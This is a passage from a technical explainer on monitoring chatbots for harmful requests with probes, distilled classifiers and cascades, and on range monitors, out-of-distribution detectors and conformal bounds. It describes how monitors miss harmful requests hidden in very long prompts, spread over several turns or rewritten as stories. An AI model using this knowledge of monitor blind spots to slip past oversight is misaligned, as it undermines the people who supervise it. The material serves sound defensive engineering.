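Unlike an extracted program, which has to agree with its circuit only on a declared set of prompts, a monitor on a public chatbot has to judge whatever users send. Companies run these monitors because safety training doesn't make a model refuse every harmful request. A second large language model can judge each conversation, but this is expensive, so engineers often train a small monitor as a fitted surrogate that gives the same verdicts. Its agreement with the large judge is known only for the data used to test it.

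### Why a large judge is too expensive

Kramár, Engels and colleagues warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost. A probe costs much less because it reads activations that the monitored model computes anyway. Linear probes only take a weighted sum of these activations, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

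In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and uses roughly 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Kimi K3, one of the language models they tested as a text monitor, uses 104 billion parameters per token, which takes about 208 billion operations, or 300,000 times as many. The probe still slows the service a little, because each token has to wait for its score. With 64 users, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with it, and by 0.6% when the probe had its own.

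Small monitors can also read text directly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that run on computers without a graphics processor. One takes about 24 milliseconds per request on such a machine, while open safety models with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds.

### Whose verdicts the monitor learns

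A distilled monitor is trained on a larger model's verdicts, so it approximates that model. The Beam probe and the classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues are distilled. The Gemini probes are not, because cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the attack prompts used to train them. But a probe trained on human labels can also fail on inputs unlike its training sample.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to reproduce the verdicts of Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety model, and tested them against more of its verdicts. Standard probes reached an AUC (the chance that a random example labeled unsafe scores higher than a random one labeled safe) of 96.5% on one dataset and 88.6% on another. Because Llama Guard supplied the test labels, these figures measure how well the probes imitate it, including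 its mistakes.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes tests with labels from the language model GPT-4o. Human annotators agreed with 86.7% of those labels, but with each other only 77.6% of the time. So when a monitor disagrees with a label, the monitor isn't always wrong.

A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads. Bakker and Louizos moved probes to another language model by describing each activation by its distances to a shared set of examples. Probes of this kind had AUCs of 94.9% and 87.5% on the two datasets with the original model, but only 86.4% and 83.6% with a new model, even after a procedure for choosing the most reliable probe to transfer.

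### The loss and the threshold

A monitor turns each input into a raw score s, and then into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let the label y be 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The usual training loss is the binary cross-entropy:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the input is harmful and 2.30 when it is harmless. Training adjusts the monitor to reduce the average loss over the sample. Kinds of input that never appear in the sample don't affect this average, so training doesn't correct the monitor's errors on them.

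*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (Li and He, 2026) offers some theoretical reassurance about data similar to the training data. It bounds the student's generalization gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. Under the paper's assumptions, the student's gap is at most the teacher's gap plus v√(2K), where v limits how much the teacher's gap varies and K measures how far the student's training process departs from the teacher's. With v = 0.01 and K = 2, the student's gap exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.02. However, the new examples must come from the same distribution as the original training data. Under distribution shift, the bound would need a further term, such as the total variation distance.

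To turn scores into verdicts, engineers choose a threshold on validation data, a set of labelled examples kept apart from training. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates. Their validation data contained ordinary short prompts and short attack prompts, so the quantity to minimize was

(50F + 5M)/55,

where F is the share of ordinary prompts flagged and M is the share of attack prompts missed. Suppose one threshold gives F = 0.3% and M = 10%, and a lower one gives F = 1.3% and M = 4%. The weighted errors are 1.18% and 1.55%, so the rule picks the higher threshold. It accepts more misses because harmful prompts are rare and false alarms affect many ordinary users.

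Alfano and colleagues instead set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, because their development data contained no harmless prompts. Tuning on that data would have lowered the threshold without any penalty for false alarms.

A threshold chosen in any of these ways can be wrong for new data even if the monitor still ranks inputs well. Suppose the raw scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of these inputs. If a new group of users raises every score by 0.5, the same threshold flags 12.6% of harmless inputs, although the ranking hasn't changed. If every score falls by 0.5, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful inputs.

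### Short training prompts and million-token inputs

The Gemini probes are a clear example of monitors being used outside their range. They monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests that could help with cyberattacks. Most were trained only on short prompts, with attack prompts under 10,000 tokens. To test them on long prompts, Kramár and colleagues placed requests among large amounts of computer code. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

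| Monitor | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored by its highest tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Selected probe, with rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
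| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean-pooled probe gives every token a score and takes the average, which dilutes a short request in a long prompt. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 1 and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but 0.0001 when the same request is in a prompt of a million tokens. Any threshold above 0.0001 misses the longer prompt.

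An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, with larger weights for tokens that look relevant. This delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the average in the example is 0.99 for the short prompt but only 0.015 for the long one, because the small weights of its 999,900 ordinary tokens add up.

The attention probe gave long harmful prompts low scores, just as it would harmless ones. It also flagged none of the long ordinary prompts, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen a perfect result and missed the failure.

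Taking the highest token score avoids dilution because extra tokens can't lower a maximum, but they can raise it. Suppose each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt then has a 0.02% chance of causing a false alarm if it is 200 tokens long, and a 63% chance if it is a million tokens long. This helps explain why the attention probe flagged 43.97% of long ordinary prompts when it used the highest scores. Another design based on maxima flagged 82.14%.

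The selected probe combines the two approaches by taking a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and returning the highest average. A window inside the harmful request averages 1 however long the prompt is. If the weights are equal, a single token scoring 1 among nine that score 0 produces an average of only 0.1, so one stray token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

Training on long prompts also works, but Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out. The redesigned probe gets most of the benefit without this expense. However, its designers knew that length was the problem and built the probe to handle it, so its success doesn't show that a probe can cope with unanticipated shifts.

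The selected probe still had difficulty with other shifts. It missed 26.25% of conversations whose harmful purpose emerged over several turns, and 42.46% of harmful requests rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% and 20.65% respectively, so some of these cases are hard for a large judge too. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were harmful conversations with several turns, which may partly explain why the probe had difficulty with them. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed with Gemini, but they describe robustness to distribution shift as unsolved.

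### A probe taught entirely by a language model

Alfano and colleagues had far more training data because a language model did the labelling. It split each conversation into segments, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It then used several calls to work through a fixed set of policy questions about each segment. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, it left the segment unlabelled. This produced more than a million labelled segments from 52,387 conversations, mostly between users and AI agents that could use tools.

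Beam's probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token, so its score can depend on earlier messages. On held-out conversations, it found 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the test labels came from the same procedure it was trained to imitate. Kimi K3 was called only once per segment, so the result doesn't mean that the probe outperformed its teacher.

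The 93.1% therefore measures fidelity to the teacher, whose labels contain errors. In harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21.0% of the segments labeled harmless, compared with 0.80% of segments in wholly harmless conversations. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged segments, many appeared to be harmful, so the probe may have been right to flag them despite their labels.

The probe was also tested on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, an outside benchmark, with each request presented alone. Using the threshold set on the original validation data, it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests. The drop from 93.1% doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the 93.1% counts segments of long conversations and the 78.7% counts isolated requests. The probe's 94.7% on user requests within its own test conversations is a closer comparison, but those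 requests came with context and had labels from a different source.

The language models did at least as well as the probe on this benchmark. At their own fixed thresholds, they caught 74.8% to 76.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.27% to 3.33% of the harmless ones, while the probe flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. All three language models also scored higher than the probe when Alfano and colleagues compared performance over false-alarm rates from 0% to 10%.

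A separate experiment isolates the effect of the training data by comparing two probes trained on datasets of about the same size. One dataset contained only synthetic conversations, in which an automated system played the user. The other mixed synthetic conversations with deployment data and conversations bought from outside suppliers. The scores below also cover false-alarm rates up to 10%, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

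| Training data | Score on synthetic conversations | Score on deployment and supplier data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixed | 0.930 | 0.836 |

The synthetic-only probe's score fell by 0.239 on the deployment and supplier conversations. Including that kind of data in the training set recovered 0.138 of the loss. The remaining 0.101 suggests that these conversations are also harder to judge. A team that tested the synthetic-only probe only on more synthetic conversations would have seen a score of 0.937 and missed both problems.

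Some shifts between training and test data lowered scores only slightly. On conversations with real tools, a probe trained on conversations with simulated tools scored only 0.012 lower than one trained on conversations with real tools. Changing the language model that generated the training conversations lowered the score by 0.029 in one direction and did not lower it in the other. The simulated tools sometimes contradicted earlier events in long sessions, but they apparently preserved the information the probe used.

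### One threshold, several kinds of traffic

The Beam probe's results also show how much the effect of a fixed threshold can vary. SWE-chat, in the last row, is a collection of real coding sessions used only to test for false alarms. Gray Swan and Handshake are outside data suppliers.

| Source of conversations | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 97.8% | 2.48% |
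| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| SWE-chat | not tested | 0.56% |

The 5% limit applied to a validation set that mixed the first four sources, not to each source separately. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but even without it, the false-alarm rate varies by a factor of 17 across the other sources. A company whose traffic is mostly ordinary coding could have far fewer false alarms than the validation data suggested, while one that serves security researchers could have many more.

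A monitor's ranking of inputs can also get worse on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which the AUC of malicious-prompt classifiers was 8 to 16 percentage points lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary tests. It also cites probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but relied on trigger words and failed to generalize.

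David and Fomin tried to improve this by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, then reading the activations at the end of the instruction. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The instruction helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gain of up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". But an instruction that only asked the model to read the message carefully lowered one model's AUC on one dataset from 83% to 63%. David and Fomin note that the method improves ranking, not calibration, so a better probe may still need a new threshold.

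### Students of Llama Guard that held up

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in August 2026. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained several small student models to reproduce its verdicts in seven categories of harm. Most labels were "safe", so the training loss for the neural students gave extra weight to harmful examples from rare categories. Without this weighting, one of the smallest students blocked 26.0% of harmful prompts instead of 48.7%.

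The teacher and students were tested on 6,361 prompts with labels that did not come from the teacher. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the seven categories. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts found.

| Model | Parameters | F1 on adversarial prompts | F1 on reference prompts | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
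| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.588 | 0.556 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 0.618 | 0.500 | 77.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 500 million | 0.568 | 0.503 | 70.8% | 3.8% |

These students matched their teacher on adversarial prompts to within statistical uncertainty, but the teacher did better on the cleaner reference prompts. DistilBERT blocked more harmful prompts than the teacher, but also about twice as many harmless ones.

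These results are good evidence that distillation can work on new datasets, but the new prompts, like the training data, were in English and came from public safety datasets. Llama Guard labelled at most the first 512 tokens of each prompt, and the Qwen student trained on at most 128. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about long conversations, where the Gemini probes had their worst failures.

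Compressing the student further can also change its verdicts. The 8-bit version of the Qwen student, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues timed on an ordinary processor, had an F1 of 0.467 on reference prompts, compared with 0.503 for the full-precision version. The 8-bit version is itself an approximation of the full-precision student, so an engineer who deployed it would need to test it separately.

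A student model can learn its teacher's errors, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected two kinds they identified. The teacher, Llama Guard, often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 examples known to contain it. It also marked as safe some prompts from datasets that contain only harmful ones, and they relabelled or removed about 240 of these. Even so, every model they tested, including the teacher, found only about 14% of harmful advice. They attribute this more to the category's definition than to the models, but measuring only how closely the student matches the teacher would not have revealed the problem, because both fail. When the models missed a harmful prompt, they usually labelled it safe rather than assigning it to the wrong category, so nothing drew attention to the error.

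### Deferring uncertain cases to the judge

A cascade uses a small monitor for easy cases and a large judge for uncertain ones. The small monitor scores each case and labels it "harmless" if the score is below a lower threshold or "harmful" if it is above an upper one. The large judge decides the cases in between.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so the combination can do better than either. The reduction in error is uncertain because the error bars overlap and because the researchers plotted the results by trying many pairs of thresholds on the test data.

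The method finds the best pair of thresholds for each cost. It starts by sending every case to the judge, then gradually gives the probe the cases with the lowest and highest scores, each time taking from the end that adds the least error per judge call saved. If nearly all low-scoring cases in the labelled data are harmless, the probe can take them with almost no loss of accuracy. But if harmful inputs of a new kind also score low, those thresholds let them through.

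For a given group of harmful inputs, the cascade's miss rate is

a + bm,

where a is the share that scores below the lower threshold, b is the share sent to the judge, and m is the judge's miss rate on that share. Suppose that for short harmful prompts a = 2%, b = 20% and m = 10%. The cascade misses 2% + 2% = 4%. For long prompts, suppose dilution pushes 88% below the lower threshold and the judge receives the other 12%. If the judge misses 6% of those, the cascade misses 88.7%. Even a perfect judge would reduce this only to 88%, because it never receives the prompts that the small monitor has confidently misjudged.

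In the earlier example, the million-token prompt had a mean-pooled score of 0.0001, about the same as harmless traffic. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would extend the uncertain range almost to zero and send nearly everything to the judge. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs could send the prompt to the judge regardless of its score.

The judge must also be reliable on the cases it receives. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper version of Flash, missed 55.41% of the long harmful prompts when used alone as a monitor, so a cascade that deferred every long prompt to it would still miss more than half of the harmful ones.

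## Checks for inputs that leave the range

A check for unfamiliar inputs needs a record of familiar ones. If a network takes only a few physical inputs, a program can compare them with the limits of the declared domain. Photographs have no such limits, so engineers often check the values the network computes internally instead.

### Range monitors

A range monitor records the interval of values that each neuron in a chosen layer takes on the training data, and raises an alarm when a new input produces a value outside it. Unlike the monitors in the previous section, it looks for unusual values, not harmful content. Together the intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, built such monitors for image classifiers:

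1. Run the network on the training images and record the values in a layer near the output, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar records into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster.
3. For a new image, take the predicted class and check whether the layer's values fall inside one of that class's boxes.
4. If they do, return the prediction. If not, return "do not know".

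The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, and it never rejects an image that was used to build the boxes. But an unfamiliar image can also produce values inside a box, and the monitor then accepts it.

A range monitor can also check an assumption that a safety proof depends on. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe a method that uses the recorded box as the declared domain. A verifier proves that the layers after the watched layer cannot turn any point in the box into an unsafe output. While the system runs, the monitor checks that each input's values at the watched layer stay in the box. The verifier has fewer layers to analyze, and nobody has to define which images are valid.

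Suppose the output is a + b, and the recorded intervals are 0 to 2 for a and 1 to 3 for b. Within these intervals the output can't exceed 5, so it stays below a limit of 6. If an image gives a = 2.5 and b = 1, the monitor raises an alarm because a is outside its interval, although the output is only 3.5. If random static gives a = 1 and b = 2, the monitor accepts it. The output of 3 is below the limit, as proved, but the proof doesn't show that 3 is a sensible response to static.

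Some range monitors allow a few neurons outside their intervals to reduce false alarms. This may be reasonable for spotting unusual images, but it invalidates the proof. In the example, setting a to 10 causes only one violation, but it raises the output to at least 11.

A server that works on encrypted data can't run these checks, so it needs ranges proved in advance.

### Detection rates and false alarms

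Boxes that fit the training data too closely cause many false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a similar early monitor, which recorded which neurons were on or off. The monitor flagged 32.92% of images for a traffic-sign network that misclassified 3.27%, so the network was right on at least nine in ten flagged images.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced false alarms by widening the record to include bounds on the values that any slightly altered version of each training image could produce. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, or from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 at ten images a second. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. However, some of the monitors Cheng tried had no false alarms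 only because they rarely raised any alarm.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how many actual errors such checks catch. They compared three checks on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. The second compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. The third is a range monitor on the layer just before the output. The table gives all figures as shares of all test images.

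| Test images | Check | Network wrong, image rejected | Network wrong, image accepted | Network right, image rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Flight position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unaltered | Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Unaltered | Range monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Unaltered | All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |
| Heavy noise | Image properties | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
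| Heavy noise | Range monitor | 4.7% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

On unaltered images, the three checks together caught about half of the errors but also rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes availability too low for safety-critical use.

Under heavy noise, the range monitor missed 94% of the errors, possibly because it examines the values behind each detected runway and may have nothing to examine when the network detects none. The check on image properties missed no errors there, but only because it rejected every image. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and this check caught only 6.0%.

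### After an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do. Cheng suggests switching off some functions or driving more cautiously. An aircraft about to land can't stop in the air, but it might hand control to the pilot or abandon the approach. Engineers have to show separately that the fallback is safe, because the proof about the network doesn't cover it.

The alarm also has to come in time. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a car processes ten images a second. At 30 m/s it travels 3 m between images, so it covers 15 m before a monitor that needs five images can react. The braking car described earlier needs another 57 m to stop from that speed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander and found that the one best at recognizing changed dynamics had a tradeoff between accuracy and delay.

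### Statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Range monitors are a type of out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence, which is often misleading. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits, it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence.

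Other detectors measure how far a layer's values are from those of the training data. A box treats each neuron separately and therefore misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of values, μ is its mean on the training data and Σ is the covariance. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pairs (2, 2) and (2, −2) could both lie in the same box, but their distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the neurons normally rise and fall together.

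Setting the threshold requires an assumption about how the neurons' values are distributed. If a single neuron's values follow a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations from the mean flags 0.3% of familiar inputs. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but guarantees only that the same limit flags at most 11% of them.

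Recent results depend heavily on how unfamiliar the test images are. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no box test with a score based on how many values leave the box, or by how much. They tested it on a classifier for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the unfamiliar images were very different from these classes, a random unfamiliar image scored higher than a random familiar one 95.1% of the time. When they were similar, this fell to 78.6%.

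In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 mislabelled photographs in ImageNet-1k's validation set that belong to none of its classes. One shows an aquarium fish but is labelled "electric ray". With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and detector they tried also accepted at least 51% of the 655. The photographs are exceptionally hard because somebody had mistaken each one for a known class, so 51% isn't a typical miss rate. But the result shows that a detector can accept most inputs of a kind its designers hadn't considered.

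Past results are also a poor guide to which detector will work on a new task. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors in seventeen domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average performance but failed badly on ImageNet. A detector that compares images with a list of unrelated words had the best worst-case performance, but it still did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

The tests used to evaluate these checks can be faulty. The same work found that one supposedly very unfamiliar image was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes an experiment whose "unfamiliar" class had been in the training data, so the detector received a lower score for correctly treating it as familiar. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that this kind of leak is common.

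A transfer argument is also difficult because unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily the ones on which the surrogate is inaccurate. A photograph of an unknown fish may keep every pre-activation in range. In the encryption tests described earlier, about one in 19 USPS digits left the ranges sampled on MNIST, although they were ordinary digits.

Some detectors discard information about magnitude, which is needed to tell whether a value has left the range. Yahiaoui and colleagues divide several of their lists of values by each list's overall magnitude, which helps with images but makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in magnitude. This step makes (1, 2) and (10, 20) identical, although a polynomial fitted on [−3, 3] is accurate for the first pair and very inaccurate for the second.

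Few detectors come with a guarantee. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports only limited work on verifying them for safety-critical uses. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does provide a guarantee for monitoring barrier certificates, which are functions meant to show that a system never enters an unsafe state. If the certificate is valid, the method limits the chance of a false alarm to a chosen level, such as 5% over 400 steps. It doesn't limit how many invalid certificates the monitor misses.

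### Conformal bounds on surrogate error

Conformal prediction bounds the surrogate's error without checking whether an input resembles those used to fit it. The analyst runs the surrogate and the original network on 999 inputs that were not used in the fitting, and sorts the errors by size. With a probability of at least 99%, the error on a new input is no larger than the 990th smallest of these errors.

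Adding the new input's error to the 999 calibration errors makes 1,000. If the new input comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration error only if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the k-th smallest of n calibration errors is at least as large as a new error with a probability of at least k/(n + 1).

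If this bound is smaller than the surrogate's margin, the original network meets the requirement on a new input with at least 99% probability. This holds regardless of the network's structure or the shape of the error distribution.

The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. For any one set, there is about a 46% chance that the true coverage is slightly below 99%. An analyst who wants more certainty can use a larger error from the list, such as the 998th smallest, which covers at least 99% of new inputs with more than 99.9% confidence.

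The bound limits how often large errors occur, but not how large they are. Up to nine of the calibration errors lie above the 990th, and a new error could be far bigger than any of them. If the approximation is a high-degree polynomial, an input outside its range could produce an error in the millions.

### When the calibration data no longer match

The count relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration errors and the new error wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The condition fails if the calibration images were taken during the day and the new ones at night, or if an attacker chooses the new input.

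Suppose an analyst calibrates a 99% error bound for the digit networks on MNIST and then uses it on the USPS digits. If every overflow produces an error above the bound, coverage falls to at most 94.82%, because 5.18% of the USPS digits overflow. The bound stays the same, so the analyst cannot detect the drop from it.

Some versions allow for a shift of limited total variation distance τ by subtracting τ from the coverage, as described in the first section. With τ = 0.03, the 990th smallest of 999 errors covers at least 96% of new inputs. Only the shift in the distribution of errors matters, which may be smaller than the shift in the inputs. But somebody has to supply τ, and the method can't detect a larger shift.

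Another version gives more weight to calibration errors from conditions that have become more common. If night images make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the new inputs, each night error gets a weight of 5 and each day error a weight of 0.56. This requires knowing these proportions, and it can't help with conditions missing from the calibration set.

If engineers can collect inputs from the new conditions, recalibrating is often simpler. They don't need human labels, because they can measure the surrogate's error by running it and the original network on the same inputs. Surrogates for cameras are harder to recalibrate, because engineers have to record real images together with the vehicle's exact state.

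### Conformal bounds in reachability analysis

A controller uses its network many times in one run, so a 99% bound for each step is much weaker than a 99% bound for the whole run. At 20 steps a second, a ten-second run has 200 steps, and the bound could fail at two of them on average. The analyst can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the largest error in each run as one calibration value. With 999 runs, the 990th smallest value bounds the error at every step of a new run with a probability of at least 99%.

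A single bound can also be needlessly wide. If a camera's distance estimate is much less accurate at 60 m than at 5 m, one bound for both distances has to allow for the larger error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead uses bounds that depend on the state.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general verification tool with a conformal mode. This mode fits a surrogate to the network, bounds the surrogate's error on a calibration set, and widens the surrogate's set of possible outputs by that bound. The tool then checks whether the widened set contains an unsafe output. Because the method needs only samples from the network, it can handle networks too large for a sound analysis.

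One test covered three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, with pixel changes of up to 1/255. The tool reported that all three held, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. With 99.9% confidence, a new input from the sampling distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. This guarantee required 9,230 calibration samples per property, the smallest number for which the second-largest error is enough to support it.

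Tumlin and colleagues note that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so the verdict is weaker than a sound proof. This matters most when an attacker is looking for a failure, because one unsafe input from the remaining 0.1% is enough.

### Testing the original at the surrogate's weak points

When the original network is available, analysts can search the declared domain for inputs where the surrogate comes closest to violating the requirement, then run the original on those inputs. If the original violates the requirement, the fault is real, however poor the surrogate is. If the original meets the requirement but differs from the surrogate by more than the assumed error, then the error bound is false, and a proof about the surrogate that relies on it does not carry over to the original. The analysts can then add those inputs to the fitting data, refit the surrogate and search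 again.

A directed search can find far more out-of-range inputs than random testing, as it did for the larger photograph network in the encryption tests. Cheng and colleagues mention a method that uses a similar loop to learn a monitor for a controller. The method searches for counterexamples to the learned monitor and runs more simulations whenever it finds one.

Using the surrogate to choose which inputs to test on the original network assumes that the surrogate is roughly right about which inputs are dangerous. Suppose the output must not exceed 1, and the surrogate returns 0.95 at input A and 0.60 at input B, while the original returns 0.93 at A and 1.20 at B. The analysts test A, where the two networks nearly agree, and never test B. Even hundreds of passed tests wouldn't give them a failure rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample.

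Analysts can find some of these cases by fitting two surrogates and comparing their outputs. Where the outputs differ, at least one surrogate must be wrong. The two degree-8 polynomials described earlier, for example, can differ outside their range. The comparison doesn't require running the original, but it misses errors that both surrogates share.

Refining a surrogate in one region can make it less accurate in another. The best quadratic for ReLU on [−3, 3] is off by 3.19 at an input of 6. Refitting it on [−6, 6] reduces that error to at most 0.375, but the largest error inside the old range can be twice as big as before. Any conformal bound also needs a new calibration set after refitting, because the refit used some of the old calibration inputs.

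### Surrogates that fail mildly

Engineers can also limit the error from out-of-range values by clipping, which replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. A surrogate fitted on [−3, 3] then treats an input of 6 as 3. In the three-layer example from the section on polynomials, an input of 6 should produce 6, but the quadratic surrogate returns 68.8. With clipping before each layer, it returns 3.19.

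The smaller error is harder to notice, because 3.19 is an ordinary output for this network, whereas 68.8 would have looked suspicious. The clipped surrogate returns 3.19 for inputs of 3, 6 and 600. If the output must stay below 5, the original network breaks the limit at an input of 6, but the clipped surrogate appears to meet it. A range monitor placed after the clipping step never raises an alarm, because every value it receives is in range. The monitor has to check values before they are clipped, or the program has to record each time it clips one.

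Clipping can extend a proof if the deployed system moves every input into D before it reaches the network. Any limit on the output that a verifier has proved for all inputs in D then holds for any input. But the network responds to the clipped input, which may not match the real situation. Suppose the braking system clips speed at 30 m/s and the car is travelling at 40 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle. The controller may treat the situation as barely safe, because full braking from 30 m/s would stop the car in 57 m, but from 40 m/s the car needs about 101 m.

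If the tail is straight, the output still shows how large the input was. With the slope-1 tail described earlier, an input of 600 gives about 600.56 after three layers. But the tail controls only the surrogate's error, and the original network may still respond badly to such an input.

### Cost, assurance and blind spots

| Safeguard | Main cost | Assurance | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
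| Range monitor | A few comparisons per neuron, and false alarms | If a proof covers the box, it applies to every accepted input | Unfamiliar inputs whose values stay in the box |
| Statistical detector | A score for each input, and false alarms | Detection rates measured on test data | Inputs that resemble familiar ones, and untested kinds of shift |
| Conformal bound | Running the original on a calibration set | A stated probability that the error stays below the bound | Larger shifts than assumed, attackers, and the size of rare errors |
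| Testing at weak points | Repeated searches and runs of the original | Any violation found is real | Faults where the surrogate looks safe |
| Clipping | A comparison per value | Values stay in the fitted range | Wrong outputs that look ordinary |
| Straight tails | A comparison per value | A known limit on the activation function's error | Bad responses by the original itself |

Engineers can combine these safeguards, but one may change what another guarantees. On the unaltered runway images, the three checks together rejected 40.8% of images. If an analyst calibrated a 99% conformal bound on all images and the system used only the accepted 59.2%, all the errors above the bound could fall among the accepted images. The bound would then be guaranteed to hold for only 98.3% of them. Applying the same checks to the calibration images before computing the bound restores the 99% guarantee.
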